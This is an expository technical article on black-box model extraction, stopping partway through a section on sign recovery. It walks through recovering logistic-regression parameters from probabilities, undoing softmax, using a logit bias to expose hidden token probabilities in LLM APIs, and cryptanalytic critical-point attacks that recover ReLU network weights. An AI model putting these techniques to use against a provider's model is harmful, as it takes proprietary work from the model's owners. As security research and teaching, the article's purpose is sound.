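# Model extraction through black-box queries: what has been recovered from small neural networks, and why large softmax models resist

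## What it means to extract a model by querying it

Model extraction is the recovery of a machine-learning model, or a working copy of one, by someone who can send it inputs and read its outputs but cannot see its internals. Companies commonly train a model at some expense, keep it on their own servers and sell predictions through an API, an interface that accepts an input and returns an answer, often for a small fee per query. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes several motives for extracting such a model, including avoiding the fee, learning about the private data used to train it, and evading it when it is used as a spam filter.

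A *query* is one input the attacker chooses. The *oracle* is the target model when the attacker can see only its answers to queries, and not even how long it took to compute them.

### Layers, logits and boundaries

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of *weights*, adds a list of *biases*, and applies a fixed non-linear function to every entry of the result. Each entry is the output of one *neuron*. Training sets the weights and biases, while the architecture is the number of layers and their widths. The most important non-linear function for extraction is the *ReLU*, max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

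The last layer usually has no ReLU. Its raw scores, one per class, are the *logits*. A classifier then applies *softmax*, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that the scores become positive numbers summing to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ its probability. A language model ends the same way, but its classes are the tokens (words and word fragments) in its vocabulary, and pᵢ is the probability that token i comes next.

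A network with only two inputs, x₁ and x₂, fits on a sheet of paper, since every possible input is a point on the sheet. Give it two hidden neurons and two classes, A and B:

h₁ = max(x₁ − 1, 0) and h₂ = max(x₂ − 1, 0)

z_A = 2h₁ and z_B = h₂ + 1

The first neuron outputs zero to the left of the vertical line x₁ = 1 and rises steadily to the right of it. That line is the neuron's *activation boundary*. The second neuron's boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 1. The two lines divide the input plane into four regions, and within each region both logits are linear functions of the input. Their slopes change only at the lines, so the network is called piecewise linear.

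The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs where the two logits are equal. Below the horizontal line, h₂ is zero and the decision boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 1.5. Above the horizontal line, it follows x₂ = 2x₁ − 2, so it bends to the right at (1.5, 1). The bend lies on the second neuron's activation boundary. The network is linear within each region, so a decision boundary can only bend where a neuron switches on or off. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, described extraction geometrically, as finding the positions and angles of the neurons' activation boundaries by querying the network.

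### What counts as a copy

Attackers have different aims, and much of the confusion about whether a model "can be stolen" comes from conflating them. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks these aims by difficulty. The easiest is task accuracy, where the copy should give the correct answer as often as possible on inputs typical of the task. An attacker with this aim uses the target only as a cheap source of labels, so it doesn't matter if the copy becomes more accurate than the target.

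*Fidelity* is how often the copy agrees with the target, including where the target is wrong. Jagielski and colleagues measured it as the share of inputs, drawn from a chosen distribution, on which the two models pick the same class. When the target makes mistakes, an attacker has to choose between fidelity and accuracy. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates this with straight lines that divide labelled points into classes. The target's line misclassifies four points. A slightly different line makes the same four errors, so it agrees with the target on every point shown. Another line classifies every point correctly, so it disagrees with the target on those four. An attacker who wants a free classifier would prefer the correct line, while one looking for inputs that fool the original needs the line that reproduces its errors.

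*Functional equivalence* is stricter still. It requires the copy to give the same output as the target on every input, including inputs nobody would normally send. Training a copy on the target's outputs, which is called distillation, does not achieve this. Jagielski and colleagues tried it on a small data set of clothing pictures, matching the copy's initial weights and the order of its training examples to the target's, which no real attacker could do. The only remaining source of difference was small irregularities in the graphics processor's arithmetic. The copies agreed with the target on 93.7% of test pictures and on 65.7% of random inputs. Distillation may still give a useful copy, but an attacker who wants equivalence has to work out the weights.

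Exact equality is too much to ask of computer arithmetic, so Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov put two tolerances into the definition. Models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr over x in S of [ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The definition means that, for an input picked at random from S, the two networks' outputs lie within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting both ε and δ to zero requires identical outputs with probability one. With δ = 10⁻⁹, one input in a billion may miss the tolerance by any amount, and the team checked such claims by running a billion random inputs through both networks. Setting δ to zero makes ε a bound on the worst-case error, which is much harder to verify. Deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even for someone holding both sets of weights (no known method stays fast in the worst case), so for δ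 = 0 the team settled for upper bounds on the error. All these guarantees cover only inputs in S, so any reported figure should be read together with the choice of S.

### Why the weights come back reordered and rescaled

Queries cannot recover the target's exact weights, because different weights can produce the same outputs. In the two-input network above, suppose we multiply the first neuron's incoming weight and bias by ten, so that h₁ = max(10x₁ − 10, 0), and cut its outgoing weight from 2 to 0.2. The neuron's output is ten times larger, but the next layer counts it a tenth as much, so z_A stays the same for every input. Listing the second neuron first, and moving its outgoing weight with it, also changes nothing that a query could detect.

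*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) expresses the rescaling and reordering of hidden neurons as matrices. Let W₁ and b₁ be the weights and biases into a hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it. For any diagonal matrix D with positive entries, replacing W₁ by DW₁, b₁ by Db₁ and W₂ by W₂D⁻¹ leaves the network's function unchanged. Replacing them by PW₁, Pb₁ and W₂Pᵀ, where P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, also leaves it unchanged. A layer of 20 neurons therefore has 20 free scale factors and 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) possible orderings.

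Rescaling works because max(cx, 0) = c·max(x, 0) for any positive c. As Deng and colleagues note, it fails for smooth activations such as sigmoid and tanh, though reordering still works there. Rescaling also fails when c is negative. Flipping the signs in the first neuron gives max(1 − x₁, 0), which has the same activation boundary but is active on the left of it. So an attacker can ignore the size of a neuron's weight vector but still has to find which side of the boundary is active.

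Deng and colleagues proved that, besides reordering and rescaling neurons, no sufficiently regular transformation of the whole parameter space leaves the function unchanged for every network of a given architecture. An individual network can still be more ambiguous. Jagielski and colleagues give the plainest case, a dead neuron, which never contributes to the output and so can have almost any weights. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) showed that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer includes networks whose weights are *identifiable*, meaning that the function fixes them up to order and scale. It also constructed networks whose weights retain some freedom even though no neuron is superfluous. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov may have run into something similar in practice. Some of their copies matched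 the target to within 2⁻⁴⁵ on all but a billionth of inputs, yet their procedure for aligning the two sets of weights failed, and they suspected further equivalences.

### What comes back from a query

How far an attacker gets also depends on the form of the model's output. Jagielski and colleagues ranked the forms of classifier output by how much they reveal. Language models add another form, sampled text, which ranks lowest.

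| Response | What one answer gives the attacker |
|---|---|
| Full logits | The raw output, to as many digits as the API prints |
| Full probabilities | The difference between any two logits |
| A few top log-probabilities | Differences among the leading classes only |
| A label | Which logit is largest |
| Sampled text | One random draw per token from the probabilities |

Papers on extraction often distinguish the *raw-output setting*, in which the attacker sees the logits or numbers from which they can be computed, from the *hard-label setting*, in which the attacker sees only the predicted class. Assuming access to full logits is mostly a theoretical convenience. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) knew of no production language model whose API returned them.

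The last row's position in the table is less certain than the others'. A single sampled token may not even be the most likely one, but an attacker who can repeat the same query can count how often each token appears, and these frequencies slowly converge on the probabilities. Estimating a probability near one half to within about 0.00005 takes roughly a hundred million samples.

### Logistic regression in d + 1 queries

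Tramèr and colleagues' attack on logistic regression shows what numerical answers are worth. Logistic regression amounts to a network with no hidden layer. Given an input x with d features, it returns the probability of one of two classes,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β)))

with d weights in w and a single bias β. Rearranged, this reads

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The left side is the log-odds, which the attacker can compute from the answer, and the right side is linear in the d + 1 unknowns. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, so d + 1 independent queries are enough to solve for the unknowns.

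Suppose d = 2 and the secret values are w = (2, −1) and β = 0.5. The query (0, 0) returns 0.6225, whose log-odds, 0.50, are the bias. The query (1, 0) returns 0.9241, with log-odds of 2.50, and subtracting the bias gives a first weight of 2.00. The query (0, 1) returns 0.3775, with log-odds of −0.50, so the second weight is −1.00. These three queries recover all the parameters, and the attacker can send them in one batch because none depends on the answer to another.

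On the two-class data sets they tried, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than 10⁻⁹. The number of queries did not depend on how much data the target was trained on. They also ran a multiclass version of the attack on Amazon's live service, targeting models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds and cost about seven cents, and the copy matched the original on every input tested.

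With a hidden layer, the equations no longer reduce to a linear system, so the team instead fitted a network to the answers by gradient descent, which can settle on a model that is close but wrong. For a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 unknowns, 2,225 queries gave 98.68% agreement on test inputs and 11,125 gave 99.96%. That is high fidelity, but it is far from showing that the weights are right. Later attacks on ReLU networks recover the weights by searching for the activation boundaries instead of fitting.

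Extraction still works when the target withholds its probabilities and returns only labels, but it takes more queries. For two-class linear models the team used an older method, due to Lowd and Meek, that searches along lines for points where the label flips. At such a point w·x + β is practically zero, which again gives a linear equation in w and β. This took about 2,050 queries on average, some 50 times as many as with probabilities. Because labels depend only on the sign of w·x + β, multiplying w and β by the same positive number changes no label, so the attacker cannot tell how confident the target was. For softmax models with several classes, reaching 99.9% agreement from labels took around 26,000 queries, about a hundred times as many as with probabilities.

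### Undoing the softmax

Softmax looks like the sort of thing that ought to protect a network. Every probability depends on every logit, through exponentials. But take the logarithm:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The term on the right that mixes everything together is the same for all classes. Subtract one class from another and it drops out:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

At the input (3, 2), the two-input network has logits 4 and 2. Softmax turns them into 0.8808 and 0.1192, whose logarithms, −0.127 and −2.127, also differ by 2. The logits' absolute values can't be recovered from the probabilities, because logits of 104 and 102 would have produced the same ones.

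That missing constant varies from input to input, as *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) points out for image classifiers. The paper subtracts the average log-probability from each log-probability, which gives each logit relative to the average logit. These relative values are exact, but they only approximate the original logits. The loss is harmless for most purposes, because adding the same quantity to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. A ReLU network behind a softmax also still shows its activation boundaries as kinks in the log-probability differences, because the difference between two piecewise-linear functions is piecewise linear. The exception is a neuron that adds the same amount to every logit, which has no effect on the probabilities.

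An output softmax does not by itself hide a model. It even makes one of Tramèr and colleagues' problems easier than they took it to be. They treated softmax regression as a non-linear system without an analytic solution, and for a model with 5 classes and 105 features they reached perfect agreement with 530 queries. In log-probability differences the system is linear, and 106 independent queries, answered to full precision, would determine everything that affects the output. (Language models also use softmax inside their attention layers, many steps before the output. There the attacker sees neither what goes in nor what comes out, and this algebra is no help.)

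That claim depends partly on the service returning probabilities at full precision. Tramèr and colleagues found that Amazon's prediction service returned 16 significant digits, while BigML's returned five decimal places. If one class's logit is 20 below another's, its probability is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which rounds to zero at five decimal places, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

An API that returns only the top few tokens hides the log-probabilities of the rest, but users can still recover them if the API lets them add a bias to chosen logits before the softmax, as OpenAI's did when Carlini, Paleka and colleagues studied it. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) gives the algebra. Suppose the top token v has a log-probability of −1.00 and another token i is too unlikely to be listed. When the user repeats the query with a bias of 10 on i, the API lists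 both tokens, i at −0.69 and v at −1.69. The bias shifts the gap between them by exactly 10, and any other change is the same for both, so the original log-probability of i is −0.69 − 10 + 1.69 − 1.00 = −10.00, a probability of about 0.00005.

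## Recovering a small network's weights from its numerical outputs

When the oracle returns numbers rather than labels, an attacker can recover the weights of a small ReLU network almost to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini et al., 2020) describes the standard attack, which searches for *critical points*, inputs at which exactly one neuron is about to switch on or off. The output's slope changes at a critical point, and the size of the change in each direction depends on that neuron's incoming weights, multiplied by one common factor.

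A network with two inputs and one hidden neuron is enough to show the arithmetic:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 · ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5)

Suppose the attacker knows the network's form but not the numbers 2, 3, 4 and −5, and can query f at any input.

### Finding where the slope changes

The attacker begins by moving along a line through the input space and measuring the slope of the output. The real attack picks lines at random, but here we can hold x₂ at 0.5 and vary x₁ from 0 to 2. Queries at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 0.01 both return 0, so the slope there is 0. Queries at x₁ = 1.99 and x₁ = 2 return 5.94 and 6, so the slope there is 6. Since the slopes differ, at least one neuron must switch on or off between these two places.

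The attacker could find the place by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval and keeping a half whose ends have different slopes, but each round gains only one binary digit of the position. Jagielski and colleagues found that the attacker can compute the position directly if only one neuron switches in the interval, because the output then consists of two straight pieces that meet where the neuron switches. The left piece has height 0 and the right piece has height 6x₁ − 6, so they meet at x₁ = 1, at height 0. A fifth query, at (1, 0.5), returns 0 as predicted, so (1, 0.5) is a critical point.

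If several neurons had switched in the interval, the fifth answer would almost certainly have differed from the predicted value, and the attacker would have split the interval and tried again on each half. Several kinks could in principle produce the predicted value by coincidence, but Carlini and colleagues report that this does not happen in practice.

### Second differences

At the critical point x*, the attacker measures how sharply the output bends in each direction. For a direction d and a small step h, the second difference is

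D(d) = f(x* + h·d) − 2f(x*) + f(x* − h·d)

If f were linear around x*, D would be zero, because the rise on one side would cancel the fall on the other. Here f bends. A step of h along the first coordinate raises the neuron's input from 0 to 3h, and a step the other way lowers it to −3h. The ReLU keeps the 3h and turns the −3h into zero, and the outgoing weight doubles what is left, so D = 6h. Along the second coordinate the same reasoning gives D = 8h. Dividing one by the other removes both h and the outgoing weight:

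6h : 8h = 3 : 4

The neuron's input is zero at the critical point (1, 0.5), which determines the bias. With weights of 3 and 4, 3·1 + 4·0.5 + b = 0, so b = −5. Dividing all three values by 3 gives weights of 1 and 4/3 and a bias of −5/3, which work equally well because the next layer's weights can offset the change in scale.

Finding the signs of the weights takes another probe. Suppose the second weight had been −4, with a bias of −1 so that (1, 0.5) is still a critical point. The step forward along x₂ takes the neuron's input to −4h and the step back takes it to 4h. The ReLU keeps only the positive value, so D is 8h again. A probe along both coordinates at once, in the direction (1, 1), distinguishes the two cases because 3 and 4 sum to 7, while 3 and −4 sum to −1.

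| Weights | D along (1, 0) | D along (0, 1) | D along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 6h | 8h | 14h |
| 3 and −4 | 6h | 8h | 2h |

With more inputs, the attacker pairs the first coordinate with each of the others in turn to learn which weights have the same sign as the first.

This ambiguity arises because the attack uses a single step size to limit rounding error. In the idealised version, the attacker steps off the boundary to one side, measures the slope in every direction, does the same on the other side and subtracts. In the example, the slopes are (6, 8) on one side and (0, 0) on the other. With a weight of −4, the first pair would have been (6, −8), so the subtraction preserves the relative signs. But measuring the slopes without crossing back over the boundary requires a second, much smaller step, and the smaller the step, the more digits the attacker loses to rounding. Carlini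 and colleagues therefore used a single larger step and resolved the ambiguity with the extra probes.

Neither version shows on which side of the boundary a neuron is active. ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u) differ only by u, a linear term that the rest of the network could supply, so finding each neuron's overall sign takes a separate procedure. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) later made that procedure much faster.

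### A whole hidden layer

At a neuron's critical point, the attacker measures the same second difference whether the layer has one neuron or a hundred. Every other neuron is either on or off at that point and stays that way if h is small enough. Each therefore contributes a linear function to the output near the point, and the second difference of a linear function is zero.

In a network with one hidden layer, a single line can supply all the critical points. Each neuron's input changes at a constant rate along the line, so if the line is long enough and not parallel to any neuron's boundary, every neuron switches exactly once. Once the attacker knows the first layer, including its signs, they can compute the hidden neurons' outputs. The network's output is a linear function of these, so ordinary least squares gives the second layer.

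The geometry behind this comes from *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* by Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018). They were worried about services that explain a prediction by highlighting the parts of the input that influenced it. The simplest such explanation is the gradient, the list of the output's slopes with respect to each input. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is a sum of one fixed vector for each active neuron. If the gradient changes between two neighbouring points, the difference is the vector of the neuron that switched on or off, up to its sign.

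Milli and colleagues proved that about n log n gradient queries are enough to recover a network with n hidden neurons, however many inputs it has, provided that the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent. An attacker without access to gradients can estimate each one from ordinary outputs, but this multiplies the number of queries by the number of inputs (784 for a 28-by-28-pixel image). In their experiments, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the target's gradients rather than recovering its weights. For a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, whereas a copy trained on ordinary outputs needed 1,000 queries.

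In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues recovered weights from the ordinary outputs of classifiers with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The attack took between about 150,000 and 1.2 million queries for networks of 12,500 to 100,000 parameters. For networks of up to 50,000 parameters, the copies gave the same label as the target on all 10,000 test images. At 100,000 parameters, they disagreed on two. The recovered first-layer weights were correct to 23 bits on average.

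About one slope estimate in 10,000 was badly wrong, which made one weight wrong. The attacker computes a neuron's bias from its weights, so the bias was also wrong, and that error affects the neuron on every input.

The team also gave three reasons for stopping at one hidden layer. In a deeper network, a search along a line finds kinks from all the layers mixed together. The attacker cannot set a deeper neuron's inputs directly, because they are the outputs of other neurons. Small errors in the first layer also grow with each later layer.

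### Boundaries that bend

The first problem, telling the layers apart, can be solved geometrically, because the boundaries of first-layer neurons are flat and those of deeper neurons bend. A flat boundary is a straight line when there are two inputs and a *hyperplane*, the equivalent of a plane, when there are more.

Suppose the two hidden neurons from the first section's network, h₁ = max(x₁ − 1, 0) and h₂ = max(x₂ − 1, 0), feed into a second-layer neuron, ReLU(2h₁ + h₂ − 3). This neuron switches on or off where 2h₁ + h₂ = 3. Below x₂ = 1, h₂ is zero, so the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 2.5. Above x₂ = 1, the boundary slants up and to the left along x₂ = 6 − 2x₁ until it reaches (1, 4). To the left of that point, h₁ is zero and the boundary runs horizontally at x₂ = 4. The boundary bends at (2.5, 1) and (1, 4), where it meets the first-layer boundaries x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 1.

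Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that a ReLU network's weights and architecture can generally be worked out from its neurons' boundaries, the inputs at which each neuron switches on or off. The proof excludes a vanishingly rare set of networks and assumes that every switch changes the slope of the output. A neuron's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. So when two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the deeper neuron, and if neither bends, the two neurons are in the same layer. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the architecture beforehand.

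The bends also reveal the weights. In the example, the direction perpendicular to the boundary is (2, 0) below x₂ = 1 and (2, 1) just above it. The direction changes only because h₂ switches on, and the two numbers in (2, 1) are the second-layer neuron's weights. The method fails for a pair of connected neurons whose boundaries never meet. In some of these cases, the weight between them has no effect on the output, so no method could recover it.

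Rolnick and Körding's theorem applies to networks of any depth. Their experiments recovered the first layer of two-, three- and four-layer networks. They also recovered the second layer of two-layer networks, though a few of that layer's weights were sometimes missing.

### Sorting the critical points and removing a layer

Carlini and colleagues also faced critical points from several layers, but they mostly avoided tracing whole boundaries. They first collected critical points along random lines without knowing which neuron each one belonged to. If all N neurons turn up about equally often, the attacker needs well over N log N points (about 150 for 40 neurons) to find at least two for each neuron.

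The attacker then takes second differences at every point as if the point belonged to the first layer. Two points on the same first-layer neuron's boundary give the same weight ratios, because that boundary is flat. Two points on a deeper neuron's boundary usually give different ratios. In the example above, the second-layer neuron would give (2, 0), (2, 1) or (0, 1), depending on where the point lies. With only two neurons in the first layer, these ratios would soon repeat and could be mistaken for first-layer ones. But a layer of 20 neurons has about a million conceivable on-off patterns, so a chance repeat is very unlikely. The attacker therefore keeps the ratios that recur, treats them as the first layer, and sets the rest aside.

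Once the first layer's weights are known, the attacker can calculate its outputs for any input and attack the second layer in much the same way. The attacker cannot vary those outputs one at a time, so they take small random steps in the original input, calculate how each step changes the first layer's outputs, and solve a system of linear equations for the second layer's weights.

The solution will be missing some weights, because about half the neurons in a layer are off at a typical input. A neuron that is off outputs zero before and after every small step, so the attacker learns nothing about the weight attached to it and has to combine results from several critical points. Suppose a second-layer neuron has the weights (2, −1, 3, 4). At one critical point the fourth input is off, and the attacker recovers (1, −0.5, 1.5, ?). At another the first input is off, and the attacker recovers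 (?, 1, −3, −4). Both lists include the second and third weights, and for each of these the value in the first list is −0.5 times the value in the second. Multiplying the second list by −0.5 and merging it with the first gives (1, −0.5, 1.5, 2), which is correct up to scale.

If the two shared entries had given different factors, the points would have belonged to different neurons. Merging the lists therefore also sorts the critical points by neuron. The completed list of ratios is the neuron's *signature*. The attacker finds the signatures of a layer's neurons, determines their signs, removes the layer and moves on to the next, until only the final linear layer remains.

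### Keeping the errors small

The attack would need no further steps if arithmetic were exact, but a second difference subtracts nearly equal numbers, so most of their digits cancel. Carlini and colleagues recovered the first layer to about 20 bits of precision, an error of roughly one in a million. By the second layer the error had grown to about one in ten thousand, which can make the third layer unrecoverable.

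To reduce the error in the recovered weights, the attacker uses them to calculate points where a given neuron should switch. The target's neuron will actually switch a tiny distance away, so the attacker searches nearby for the true critical points and solves for the weights again, requiring the neuron's input to be zero at all of them. This cut the relative error in a layer's weights from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ or better. A search occasionally finds a different neuron's boundary, so the attack fits the weights with a method that tolerates outliers and keeps the old values whenever the new ones are no better.

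### What the attack recovered

Carlini and colleagues reported results for six networks. The table below lists each network's layer widths from input to output, so 784-128-1 has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output. The errors are upper bounds on how far the copy's output can be from the target's. The earlier attack is by Jagielski and colleagues for the two networks with one hidden layer, and by Rolnick and Körding for the next two.

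| Network | Weights | Earlier attack: queries | Earlier attack: error | 2020 attack: queries | 2020 attack: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 300,000 | 23 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 1.2 million | 34 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 4.2 million | 0.09 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 34 million | no recovery in ten attempts | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
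| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | none reported | none reported | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | none reported | none reported | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

(The paper prints 420 weights for the 10-20-20-1 network, but its layer widths give 620.)

The best-known result is in the second row. Extracting a network with 100,480 weights took 2²¹·⁵ queries, or about 30 per weight, and less than an hour of computing. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 2⁻²⁵. Extracting the network with 4,020 weights took 2¹⁸·⁵ queries, or about 90 per weight, and gave a much smaller error of 2⁻⁴⁰·⁴.

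The figure of 100 times fewer queries than earlier work in the paper's abstract applies to the networks with two hidden layers, where the new attack used about 64 times fewer queries in one case and 240 times fewer in the other. With one hidden layer, it needed two to two and a half times as many queries as the old attack but was more accurate.

The errors of 23 and 34 are surprising because the copies had agreed with their targets on nearly every test image. An occasional badly wrong weight probably explains them. Such a weight might change very few labels on pictures of digits but still make the output very wrong on some other input. A bound on the worst-case error reveals this problem even when fidelity on a test set would not.

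The paper describes the set of test inputs, S, in two ways. Its introduction defines S as a cube in which every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. Its results section uses a ball whose radius equals the number of input coordinates, which the team considered large enough to explore both sides of every neuron. With 784 coordinates, the ball extends 784 units from the origin, while the furthest corner of the cube is 28 units away, so the ball is a far more demanding test.

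It is also unclear how realistic the targets were. The 2020 paper's abstract describes the 100,000-parameter network as trained on MNIST. But *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024), which combined the attack with later improvements in a single codebase, states that all the 2020 tests used networks trained on random data. The parameter count is a poor guide to how many layers the attack recovered, since the 100,000-parameter network had one hidden layer and the largest network with two or three had 4,020 weights.

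### Neural networks as ciphers

The word "cryptanalytic" in the paper's title refers to an analogy between ReLU networks and block ciphers. A block cipher such as AES uses a secret key to encrypt data in fixed-size blocks, working in rounds. Each round mixes the block linearly, then applies a small non-linear substitution to many pieces of it in parallel. A ReLU network similarly alternates linear and non-linear steps, and its weights correspond to the key. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker encrypts pairs of texts that differ slightly and studies how the outputs differ. Taking second differences of a network's outputs applies the same idea, and removing a recovered layer resembles stripping a round from a cipher.

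Carlini and colleagues argue that it would be "deeply surprising" if neural networks turned out to be secure against an attacker who can choose the inputs. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand such attackers, even though this was their main aim. Designers of neural networks want accuracy and have never tried to resist this kind of attack.

The same paper lists several differences between extracting a network and breaking a cipher. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken if someone can distinguish its output from random data, whereas extraction succeeds only if it recovers the weights. A network typically turns many numbers into a few, while a block cipher's output is as long as its input. Networks also compute with rounded real numbers, which causes much of the practical difficulty.

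ReLU networks are also more predictable than good ciphers, which helps the attacker. A tiny change in the input to a good cipher produces an output that looks unrelated to the original, but a ReLU network's output changes in exact proportion to a tiny change in the input until some neuron switches. This regularity makes second differences very informative. The argument from design is a good reason to expect weaknesses in networks, but it doesn't show how the difficulty of exploiting them grows with size, because a system can be hard to attack even if nobody designed it to be.

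### The conditions of the experiment

In their conference talk, Carlini and colleagues said that queries can reveal a network's hidden parameters, but with a long list of qualifications. One was that they had reached at most 40 bits of precision, when 64-bit numbers might in theory allow 56. The paper states its assumptions more formally.

| Assumption | What the attack uses it for |
|---|---|
| Known architecture | Knowing how many layers and neurons to look for |
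| Arbitrary real inputs | Taking tiny steps around a critical point |
| Complete numerical outputs | Measuring slopes and second differences |
| 64-bit arithmetic | Subtracting nearly equal numbers without losing the result |
| A single output number | Simplifying the algebra |
| ReLU activations throughout | Having flat pieces separated by kinks |

Carlini and colleagues regarded only the last of these as fundamental, because a network with smooth activations has no kinks to find. The single output is mainly a convenience, since an attacker who sees several logits can use just one, and an attacker who sees probabilities can use a difference of log-probabilities. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) instead used all the outputs together and found that this improved the numerical estimates at 64-, 32- and 16-bit precision.

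Precision is a more serious restriction. In the first example, with h = 0.001, the second differences are 0.006 and 0.008. If other neurons add about 10 to the output, neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0078 apart, so rounding can erase either difference and with it their 3:4 ratio. At 64 bits the spacing is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. A larger h would help, but might make another neuron switch during the measurement. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), which studies convolutional networks running in 16-bit arithmetic, rules out such attacks on its own targets, partly because of the precision and partly because of the architecture.

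An attacker also may not be able to submit arbitrary real inputs. An image service that accepts ordinary 8-bit pixels allows 256 values for each, so the smallest step on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 0.004. The number of queries would not be much of an obstacle for networks this small, though. At the rate Tramèr and colleagues paid Amazon, three million queries would cost a little over $300.

The experiment is weak evidence about deployed systems. It did not attack a real service, and Carlini and colleagues concede that adding noise to the computation, detecting the attack or returning only labels would each easily defeat it. Rolnick and Körding also say that noisy outputs would easily defeat their own method.

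The recovery of small networks' weights is strong evidence against the assumption that a network's weights are safe if only its outputs are visible. Work on *secure inference* often relies on this assumption. It uses cryptographic protocols that let one party run another's private model on its own data, and these protocols are designed to reveal nothing about the model beyond what can be inferred from its predictions. For these small networks, practically everything could be inferred from the predictions. One successful extraction, even under idealised conditions, is enough to refute a general assumption of safety.

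Some networks resist extraction even under the same conditions. Jagielski and colleagues showed that a network can be built whose output is zero except in a minute part of the input space, so that finding that part takes a number of queries exponential in the network's width. Trained networks are presumably less extreme, but the 2020 results cover only a handful of them, with at most three hidden layers. The algorithm as written has no depth limit, but in practice it failed beyond the third hidden layer. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) found that more computing power would not have been enough to fix this, because the procedure for recovering signatures was incomplete.

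## Larger and deeper ReLU networks: signs, depth and rounded outputs

The 2020 attack quickly reached its limits as networks grew, and researchers first attributed this to the difficulty of recovering neurons' signs. A neuron's signature does not determine its overall sign, and the attacker needs the signs of every neuron in a layer before moving on to the next.

Second differences cannot supply the sign. Take the one-neuron network from the previous section, 2 · ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5), and reverse the neuron to get 2 · ReLU(−3x₁ − 4x₂ + 5). Both outputs are zero at the critical point (1, 0.5). A step of h along x₁ raises the original network's output to 6h and leaves the reversed network's at zero, while a step back does the opposite. The second difference is therefore 6h for both. The two versions of a neuron differ only by a linear term, whose second difference is zero:

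ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u

With a single neuron, the attacker could just look for the side where the output is flat, but in a larger network the other neurons usually make the output slope on both sides.

Carlini and colleagues could find the signs quickly when each layer was about half as wide as the one before. Otherwise they tried every combination of signs in a layer. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for 10 neurons, about a million for 20 and about 10⁷⁷ for 256.

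### Finding the signs without trying them all

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, by Isaac Canales-Martínez, Adi Shamir and colleagues, replaces this search with three methods, each suited to different layers. The work they require grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.

For the first two hidden layers, the attacker solves a system of linear equations. Suppose a layer has two neurons and that, at some input x, the recovered weights give them inputs of 2 and 3. Either value might really be negative. The attacker nudges x so that both values rise by h, and the output rises by 2h. Another nudge raises the first value by h and lowers the second by h, and the output again rises by 2h. If c₁ and c₂ are the effects of the two values on the output, then

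c₁ + c₂ = 2

c₁ − c₂ = 2

so c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 0. The second neuron has no effect on the output, so it must be off at x. Its true input is −3, and the attacker reverses its weights. The first neuron does affect the output, so it is on and its recovered sign is right.

For n neurons this takes only n + 1 queries, but it needs n independent nudges. The attacker can nudge only the network's own input, and neurons that are off in earlier layers block some of the changes. In the 256-neuron layers of the team's main test network, an average of about 127 independent directions remained after the first hidden layer and about 68 after the fourth. The method can still work on the second hidden layer if the layers don't get wider, because the attacker can usually find an input that switches on every neuron in the first.

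For the middle layers, the team introduced the *neuron wiggle*. From a critical point of the target neuron, the attacker moves the network's input slightly in the direction that most changes the neuron's input, then returns to the critical point and moves the same distance the opposite way. The neuron passes the change on only on its active side, so the network's output should change more on that side.

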